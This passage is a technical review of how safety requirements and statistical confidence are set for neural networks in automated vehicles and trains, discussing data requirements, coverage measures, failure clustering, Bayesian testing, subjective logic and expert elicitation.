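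In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so the reward function takes the place of a requirement. It is a poor substitute because the controller can trade safety for other rewards. Suppose a car earns one point per metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a collision. Overtaking gains 20 metres but has a 1% chance of a crash, so it earns 20 − 10 = 10 points on average, and the car learns to overtake. To rule out the same manoeuvre at a crash probability of one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 20 million points. Even then, the car might never have such a crash in training, and so never learn to avoid it.

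ACAS Xu's developers likewise optimised its table to reduce collisions while keeping unnecessary alerts low. Evaluators often compare the number of near-collisions with and without such a system, but Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A developer can use rewards for training, but has to state the tolerable probability of a collision separately and test the finished controller against it.

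### One network from camera to steering

Rueß and Burton mention an experimental NVIDIA car as an exception to the usual division between perception and planning. Its network turned camera images directly into control commands, and many newer driving models turn sensor data into a planned path. End-to-end networks like these don't have to output the lane offset, and without that output the 0.3-metre limit can't be applied.

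The limit can instead apply to the steering command. In the lane example, a correction *c* is safe if |*x* − *c*| ≤ 0.4. A car 0.5 metres to the right of the centre must move between 0.1 and 0.9 metres to the left. A developer can test this on a track with accurate position measurement, without knowing how the network computed the correction. If the network fails, though, the developer can't tell whether it estimated the offset wrongly or responded wrongly to a correct estimate.

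This works because a single number describes the situation. On a city street, the safe commands depend on every nearby road user and what each will do next, so no expert can list them for all situations. The developer instead has to set requirements on what the vehicle does in specified scenarios, such as completing a route without a collision.

Recordings are a poor substitute for such tests. A network that swerves off a real road, as one did in Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests with pixelated images, could still meet a limit on steering error in recorded images.

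A developer could also test on paired routes, like those in *Fail2Drive*, and require that the success rate fall by no more than two percentage points when testers add something unfamiliar to a route. The rule-based program in that study would have met this limit, but it had full information about the scene. Like the human baseline for frost, this requirement limits only the drop, so it also needs a minimum success rate.

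Some end-to-end models, such as one that Poh and colleagues tested, also output a map or boxes around objects. A perception requirement on this output constrains the driving only if the planned path depends only on that output. Otherwise, the network could mark every pedestrian correctly and still steer towards one.

An envelope can also guard an end-to-end network, but it needs a source of distance measurements. If that source is a lidar, the lidar and its software need a limit on distance error, even though the network that drives the car has no such limit.

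## Can data, known weaknesses and observed failures supply requirements?

The limits in the previous section come from physics that experts already understand. Developers can also draw requirements from sources that need less prior knowledge of the task: training data, the known weaknesses of neural networks, and the observed failures of an existing network.

### Requirements on the data

Training data acts as an implicit specification, so a developer can set requirements on the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* publishes a full set of data requirements for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The operating domain is deliberately small, limited to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the set contains 20 requirements under four headings.

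| Heading | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 7 | Every image shows a road as seen from a vehicle |
| Completeness | 7 | The images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balance | 3 | The mix of people is fair with respect to gender |
| Accuracy | 3 | No box is more than 10% larger than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian |

A short program can check the distances, but someone has to decide what mix of people is fair. The SMIRK team started from the mix of pedestrians killed on Swedish roads (57% men, 31% women, 12% children and young people) and raised the share of women, so the finished collection has 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children.

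These shares don't hold for the images the network was trained on. The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures, and the team used different ones for training and testing so that the network would be tested on people it had never seen. The training images contain two men and one woman. A child and a male construction worker appear only in the final test. The collection as a whole therefore meets the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the training set does not.

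The final test used about 209,000 images. The network alone raised too many false alarms, so SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, which rejects detections that don't resemble the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

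Neither version meets all three requirements as the team wrote them. The safety case reports a pass on the third requirement because it uses a limit of 3%, although the written requirement allows only 1%.

Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false alarms and 2,762 correct detections, all of people less than 50 metres away. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these correct detections. His miss rate over all distances rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, probably because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once, so one mistake could make it ignore him for the rest of an encounter. This did not happen in the four simulated drives that included him, and the car braked.

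The simulator labels its images perfectly, so SMIRK met its accuracy requirements without extra work. For real images, *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents. The client and the labelling firm first fill in a card that covers the purpose of the labels, the operating conditions, legal limits, tools, checks and who may change the guidelines. They then write rules for ordinary cases, edge cases and cases to leave out. A rule might specify whether a pedestrian's reflection counts as a pedestrian. In a preliminary evaluation, Peng and colleagues checked their method against 18 known types of labelling error. This can show whether the method addresses each type, but not whether labellers make fewer mistakes when they use it.

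### How many combinations are enough?

Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, already give over a million combinations. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) therefore counts the pairs of values that the data cover. If a road can have three kinds of weather, three surfaces and two shapes, there are 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. An image of a straight stone road in sunshine covers three of them, and an image of a curved tarmac road in rain covers three more, so together they cover 6 of the 21. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs of conditions with four combinations each, which gives 760 pairs of values to cover.

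This target is very easy to meet, since eight images can cover all 760 pairs. One image has none of the conditions, and each condition appears in a different set of four of the other seven images. There are 35 such sets, enough for every condition to have its own. Any two sets overlap, and each contains an image that the other lacks, so every pair of conditions appears in all four combinations. A developer could therefore report 100% coverage with eight images even if none showed a child at night in the rain. Pairwise coverage is useful for finding gaps, but a full score is very weak evidence that the data are complete.

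The SMIRK team used the same idea to cut 2,430 combinations to 25 simulated drives, which they describe as covering all pairs. But 25 drives can't cover all pairs, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30, and each drive covers only one of these. The published list includes 21 of the 30. The team may have left out some pairs because they could not lead to a collision, but the list also omits a child walking towards the car in the middle of the road, who could be hit.

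Only one of the 25 drives has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car. The car started at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s, even though SMIRK had detected her at the first opportunity and signalled the brakes. She started 20 metres away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² would have slowed to between 3 and 4 m/s before reaching her, so the fault was probably outside the network. In another drive, the car hit a pedestrian at 3.1 m/s. Both drives passed because the test required only that the car begin to brake.

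### Who decides which conditions matter?

Someone has to name the conditions before their pairs can be counted, and checklists help with this. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, adapts a method from the chemical industry. Reviewers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the imaging process, from the light sources to the camera. Applying "more" to light sources might remind them that a low sun can also reflect off a wet road. Situation coverage, an idea from the University of York, counts whole situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. Experts can then shorten the list, as in the 2025 York lane-keeping study, but for an opaque network they have to guess what to drop.

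In practice, the choice often depends on the available tools. The SMIRK team took its pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) leave the choice of data measures outside their method and note that developers use the ones they have tools or expertise for.

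Their method starts from such a measure, for example pairwise coverage. Developers add test images until the measure reaches its target, favouring images that lower the network's score because the aim is to expose defects. Someone has to filter the suggestions, since a coverage tool may suggest a scene that is "sunny with snow and a rainbow". In trials on a stop-sign recogniser and a railway track detector, the scores fell as intended. A test set built this way is good for finding faults, but it contains disproportionately many difficult images, so the miss rate on it doesn't estimate the miss rate on the road.

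Reviewers can also estimate how many problems they have overlooked. The SMIRK team had several people inspect its requirements independently, then applied capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to miss the same problems, the estimate will be too low.

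### Checking for known weaknesses

Neural networks share many weaknesses whatever their task, so a developer can begin with a list from the research literature. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to turn such a list into requirements. A team of safety, AI and domain experts selects the concerns that apply, breaks each into specific goals, and writes pass-or-fail requirements for the evidence. The developers then measure the network and correct it until it meets every requirement.

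They illustrate the method with a driverless regional train, for which one network marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to the track. They work through three concerns and derive ten requirements, including these:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Inspectors review more than *x*% of the labels |
| Inaccurate labels | Training on deliberately corrupted labels changes performance by at most ε |
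| Problems with synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by at most ε |
| Lack of robustness | Performance reaches a set threshold in each listed condition, such as dust on the lens |
| Lack of robustness | Experts approve an argument that deliberate attacks are not relevant |

The goals make vague concerns specific. For labels, they raised the question of whether "track" means only the metal rails or the whole track structure, which two labellers could easily answer differently. The resulting table also lets an auditor see which concerns nobody has addressed.

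But every threshold in the example is still a symbol rather than a number, and Schnitzer and colleagues report no measurements. They leave the same team of experts to choose the numbers, which requires the knowledge that was missing at the start. A bad network could also meet some of the requirements. For example, a detector that performed equally badly on real and synthetic images would meet the third one.

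The performance measure has a similar problem. Schnitzer and colleagues use IoU, here calculated on the predicted and true track pixels. Suppose the camera image shows straight, level track from 10 metres ahead to the horizon. The rails converge in the image, so the share of track pixels beyond *d* metres is (10/*d*)², and only 1% lie beyond 100 metres. A detector that missed all track beyond 100 metres could still have an IoU of 0.99, although a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 metres to stop.

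Showing that the listed concerns are absent therefore doesn't prove that the train is safe. The list may omit a weakness, and the goals may not capture all of a concern. The robustness requirement also covers conditions one at a time, so a detector could cope with fog or a dirty lens alone but fail when they occur together. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their method doesn't estimate the probability of harm, and they present it as one part of a wider safety case.

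### Grouping failures so that experts can name the cause

An existing network's failures can show what the requirements left out, but there may be thousands to examine. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, group failures automatically so that an engineer has to look at only a few from each group.

Their method starts with every test image the network got wrong. A second network, trained on everyday photographs, converts each image into 512 numbers, which a standard statistical step reduces to 256. A clustering algorithm then searches for dense groups of similar images. The engineer views about five images from each group and names what they have in common. The method doesn't need access to the failing network's internals, so a car maker could use it on a network whose supplier keeps the details secret.

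In one example, a network that classifies the position of a driver's head made 1,580 mistakes, which formed 20 groups, so the engineer would need to view only 100 images. Attaoui and colleagues used simulated faces, so they knew the exact angle of every head and eye and could list values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned to the boundary between two classes. For three networks, the groups covered 64%, 80% and 92% of these values.

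They also asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images in a group had in common. With five images, 89% of the answers were correct, compared with 74% with 15, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students were not safety experts, and they chose from a list of possible causes, which is much easier than naming one unprompted.

The groups also have limits that matter for safety. The algorithm sorts images by appearance, so it may put night scenes together even if the network failed on them for different reasons. With the settings in the head example, it can't form a group from fewer than nine similar images, however dangerous the network's mistake.

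Once engineers have identified the cause of a failure, they can write a requirement that addresses it. If a pedestrian detector often misses people under umbrellas, they can require more images of such people in the training data and set a minimum recall for detecting them.

### Revising requirements after simulated crashes

*From Failure to Alignment* makes this step systematic in a framework called REAL, which builds on Zave and Jackson's formula relating specifications, requirements and domain assumptions. A search program assembles simulated scenarios from a list of road users, surroundings and behaviours, and favours those that end in collisions or bad braking. A crash counts as a failure only if the scenario lies within the operating domain. Engineers group the failures under "obstacles", conditions that prevent the system from reaching a goal. They then change the system, the requirement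 or the stated assumptions, and test again.

The researchers tried this on an automated braking system with a small YOLOv5 detector. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was more stable. Fog and clothing that blended with or outshone the background caused further failures. The researchers then tried five kinds of change:

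| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and the car also braked successfully in fog |
| Further training on 50 failure images | Almost no improvement |
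| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Revised requirements | Not measured |

These results show that a failure can lead engineers to a useful fix, but not that REAL finds better requirements than another process would, because the researchers didn't compare it with any other process and involved no outside stakeholders. A car that brakes gently at 30% confidence will probably also slow down more often for objects that aren't there, but the results don't include a count of needless braking.

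Engineers can also derive the wrong requirement from a real failure if they misread its cause. The researchers attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer computing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That delay can hardly explain a collision by itself, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the additional 1.6 milliseconds. The revised requirements nevertheless include a limit on computing time.

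Changing the assumptions solves the problem only if somebody can enforce the new ones. If a car fails in dense fog, the developer can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, and the operator can keep the car parked in those conditions. But if the car fails because a pedestrian is too small, the developer can't exclude small pedestrians from a public street, because nobody can keep children away from it.

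### Gaps that no failure has revealed

Requirements drawn from data or observed failures have the same gaps as those sources. Besides pedestrians, the SMIRK team put only spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders in its simulator, so the low rate of false alarms is not evidence of how the system handles deer or road signs. Attaoui and colleagues assume that the test set represents the real world, so they leave out of retraining any images unlike a known group of failures. A cause of failure missing from the test set is therefore missing from the retraining too. REAL can search only the scenarios its list can produce, and its developers don't claim that the search is complete.

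One defence of these methods is that experts judge a concrete failure more easily than they foresee one, and two examples give this some support. In the protein project that Amershi and colleagues describe, the biochemists could say what was wrong with a proposed grouping, although their objections did not show how to set the clustering algorithm. Similarly, the people who inspected SMIRK's draft requirements noticed that none covered the size and appearance of pedestrians. However, none of the studies in this section compares what experts recognised in a failure with what the same experts had predicted.

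The reply also depends on somebody showing the experts the failure in a form they can recognise. SMIRK's published results list the rejected construction worker under "males", and its log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden people but not him. If the team had grouped the missed images by appearance, his work clothes would probably have stood out. But no grouping could have shown how SMIRK responds to a worker kneeling in the road, because every pedestrian in its data is upright.

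## How much confidence can thin evidence support?

SMIRK's developers tested their network on about 209,000 images without learning how it responds to a kneeling worker. After any such test, the network may still not meet the requirement, because the test covers only a sample of what it will encounter. The requirement may also be the wrong one, because a network can meet it perfectly and still injure someone the requirement doesn't cover. More testing reduces the first doubt but does little about the second if the test cases come from the same list of conditions as the requirement.

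### Testing without a failure

Pai's target for the aircraft braking aid, at most one missed sign in 5,000, is simple enough to test directly. Suppose the true probability of missing a sign is *p*. If encounters with signs are independent, the probability of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants an unacceptable network to pass at most 5% of the time needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

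The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996. Conversely, *n* encounters without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a target of 2×10⁻⁴, *n* is about 15,000. Each encounter counts once, however many correlated frames it contains. (Pai's 26,393 samples, from Hoeffding's inequality, test only the recall of 0.9.)

The York lane-keeping study's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 300 million hours of driving to demonstrate. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and strictly would have to start again whenever the developer changed the network.

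A network also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing:

| True probability of missing a sign | Chance of 15,000 encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ (exactly on target) | 5% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 22% |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 74% |

If a network misses one sign, its developer can't make the same claim after 15,000 encounters. A test that allows one miss needs about 23,700 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 31,500.

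Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes how likely the test was to expose a bad system. It isn't the probability that this system is good, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

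### Adding only what an expert will defend

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure probability is before the test, and updates it with the results. Few experts can defend a complete distribution. If they choose one for convenience, they add unjustified assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on those assumptions after a test with no failures.

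Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a limited statement from the expert, such as "I am 90% sure that the network misses at most one sign in 50,000". The method then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this statement gives.

For the braking aid, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 2×10⁻⁵, the highest miss rate the expert's statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the target of 2×10⁻⁴, where an unacceptable network is hardest to detect. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the network meets its target is at least

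0.9 · (1 − 0.00002)ⁿ / [0.9 · (1 − 0.00002)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 4,150 encounters. Zhao and colleagues applied the same calculation to the claim that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, starting from an expert's belief that the cars are 100 times safer.

| Expert's confidence before testing | Encounters without a missed sign | Miles without a death |
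|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,150 | 69 million |
| 10% | 28,600 | 476 million |
| Conventional test, no prior | 15,000 | 275 million |

The method never supports a claim of a lower failure rate than the one the expert vouched for. In this example, no amount of testing could show that the network misses fewer than one sign in 50,000.

A single missed sign greatly increases the testing required. The most sceptical view consistent with the expert's statement is then that a good network would be almost perfect, so the miss probably came from a bad one. If the expert also says that no network could miss fewer than one sign in a million, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters in total. If the expert is more optimistic about what is possible and puts that limit at one in a billion, the total rises to about 65,000.

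Software updates require more driving too. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. If the expert is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed from scratch, because the expert's strong initial belief applied only to the first version.

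The main difficulty is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes also drawing it from the network's own development, including proofs of robustness. Such proofs don't show that the network's answers are right, so they are a weak reason to be 90% sure of a pedestrian detector. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions don't change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another.

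Even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Suppose the log shows one needless intervention, and the expert has set a lower limit only on the total failure probability. Under the worst prior, a good monitor sometimes misses dangers but never intervenes needlessly. The logged intervention then rules out a good monitor, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no further testing can restore it.

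If the log records only "one failure", the same expert can return to 95% confidence after enough further testing. Recording less detail therefore gives a more favourable result for the same monitor. To avoid the collapse to zero, the expert has to justify a separate lower limit for each kind of failure.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

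belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight that makes uncertainty complete before any evidence arrives and lets it shrink as evidence accumulates.

| Signs detected | Signs missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 980 | 20 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

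The measured recall is 0.98 in both of the last two rows, but the uncertainty is ten times larger for the smaller sample. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, from which a developer can calculate a range. For 98 detections and two misses, the 95% range for recall is 0.930 to 0.994. The measured value would meet a requirement of 0.95, but the lower end of the range would not.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use this approach to judge a KPI when other evidence casts doubt on it. They multiply the belief and disbelief in the KPI by their belief in the supporting evidence, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Their network detected 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for sample size gave a lower limit of 95.6%. Also accounting for how well the network's confidence scores matched its results reduced this to 94%, the highest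 figure they would use for safety. When they assumed that the data covered 99% of the operating domain, the lower limit fell to 91%, and at 90% coverage it fell to 70%.

These reductions go in a sensible direction, but their size is hard to justify. The method penalises the ten missed signs twice, because they lower the recall and also worsen the score for the network's confidence. The adjustment for coverage can also be far too small. The eight images that achieve full pairwise coverage of 20 conditions would give a belief in the coverage of 760/762, or 0.997. Herd and Burton acknowledge that they still need to check how well the results capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

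*A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Burton and Zacchi, 2024) applies subjective logic to safety contracts, which state what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. A contract makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to judge how strongly to believe them.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Both methods depend on expert judgement, and so does any decision about whether a requirement is the right one. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgements. For example, experts might look at several failure scenarios and say how much each would surprise them. NUREG-1150, an American study of nuclear risk, used formal elicitation when experiments and analysis gave too little evidence about a quantity. Salako and Muhammad note that these procedures aim to make judgements transparent, repeatable and less biased, but don't uncover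 a true prior that the expert already had.

Roger Cooke's method, set out in 1991, also tests the experts. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every unknown quantity, aiming for the truth to lie between the low and high values 90% of the time. The experts do the same for about ten calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out.

Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of ten answers and another's contain five. An expert whose ranges contained the answer 90% of the time in the long run would do as badly as the second only about once in 600 tries. Cooke's statistical test, which also uses the experts' middle values, would give the second expert little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a range from zero to a million nearly always contains the answer but is useless. The organisers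 then use these weights to combine the experts' distributions.

The method has a fairly good record. In 2017, Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies, calculating weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, on a score that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. However, Cooke was judging his own method, and the test used only calibration questions because the true answers to the questions of real interest are rarely known.

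Suitable calibration questions are harder to find for a neural network. A traffic engineer's estimate of how many pedestrians use wheelchairs is easy to check, but a good estimate is little evidence that the engineer can predict what will make a detector fail. It would be better to ask experts to predict the recall of earlier networks with mud on the lens or at dusk, and then measure it. Even so, ten questions can show whether an expert's "90% sure" is about right, but not whether "99.99% sure" is. Weighting the answers also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought to ask about.

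### Doubts about the requirement itself

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace doubt about a network's safety to the specification, the data and the network itself, and examine how each weakens the argument that the network is safe. Applied to a pedestrian detector, their analysis raises problems like these:

| Weak point | Example | Possible response |
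|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | Nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian | Require detection of all obstacles, or restrict where the car drives |
| Imperfect data | The images come from another region, or the labels are wrong | Check the labels and compare the data with the operating domain |
| Unproven argument | The chosen KPIs may not capture the failures that cause harm | Analyse measured failures and revise the KPIs |

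A confidence interval covers very little of this uncertainty. The range of 0.930 to 0.994 for the 98 detected signs allows for chance in the sample, but it assumes that the test signs are typical of those in service and that missing a sign is the failure that matters. Burton and Herd argue that when developers are unsure what belongs in the specification, they may be able to make only a qualitative judgement during development.

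Such doubts can still outweigh the statistical ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developers overlooked a type of sign mounting that makes the network miss one sign in 100. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 5×10⁻⁴ to the overall probability of a miss, which is 2.5 times Pai's target. If the test also leaves out that mounting, 15,000 successful encounters don't reduce this contribution.

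Burton and Herd conclude that developers may be able to make a convincing safety case if they understand either the task and its environment or the network very well. If the task, environment and network are all highly uncertain, Burton and Herd consider a convincing case inconceivable with the methods of 2023. An opaque pedestrian detector on an open city street seems to fit that description. They recommend restricting where and how the system operates, then loosening the restrictions as experience in service resolves specific doubts.

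The standards don't specify how much doubt is acceptable. Under ISO 21448, developers should argue that few unknown conditions remain that could trigger dangerous behaviour. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "few". They propose that management and regulators take responsibility for part of the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the system after release.

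In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for ways to bring the evidence for AI up to the level expected of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose a framework that combines several extensions to existing methods, and say only that these "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

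### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can object that putting a number on a judgement makes it look more exact than it is. Burton and Herd themselves note that methods for calculating confidence in a safety case need reliable input values, but that these values are uncertain and subjective.

For the braking aid, the developer needs about 8,700 encounters without a miss if prior confidence is 80%, and about 4,150 if it is 90%. An expert who claims 95% already has the required confidence, so the developer needs no test. Few people could explain why they were 95% sure of a network and not 90%, yet that difference removes the need for about 4,150 encounters. Subjective logic has a similar weakness, because its uncertainty depends on a weight conventionally set to 2. With 98 detections and two misses, raising that weight to 10 would increase the uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.09.

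The usual reply is that a safety case without such numbers contains the same judgements in a form nobody can check. When a developer writes that testing was "sufficient", somebody has decided how much prior confidence to place in the network, perhaps without noticing. The York lane-keeping study's accuracy requirement of 0.889 has this problem, because a reader can't tell which belief about the safeguards would justify it. If an expert writes "90%", a reviewer can at least ask why and repeat the calculation with 80%.

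This reply justifies stating the inputs, but it doesn't justify relying on a single output. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the analysis whenever clearly different values remain defensible. If one expert defends 90% for the braking aid and another only 10%, the developer can report that the first value requires 4,150 encounters and the second 28,600. A test of 28,600 encounters without a miss would satisfy both experts that the network meets its target, provided they agree that the encounters represent normal service. More encounters won't settle a disagreement about what the test should contain.
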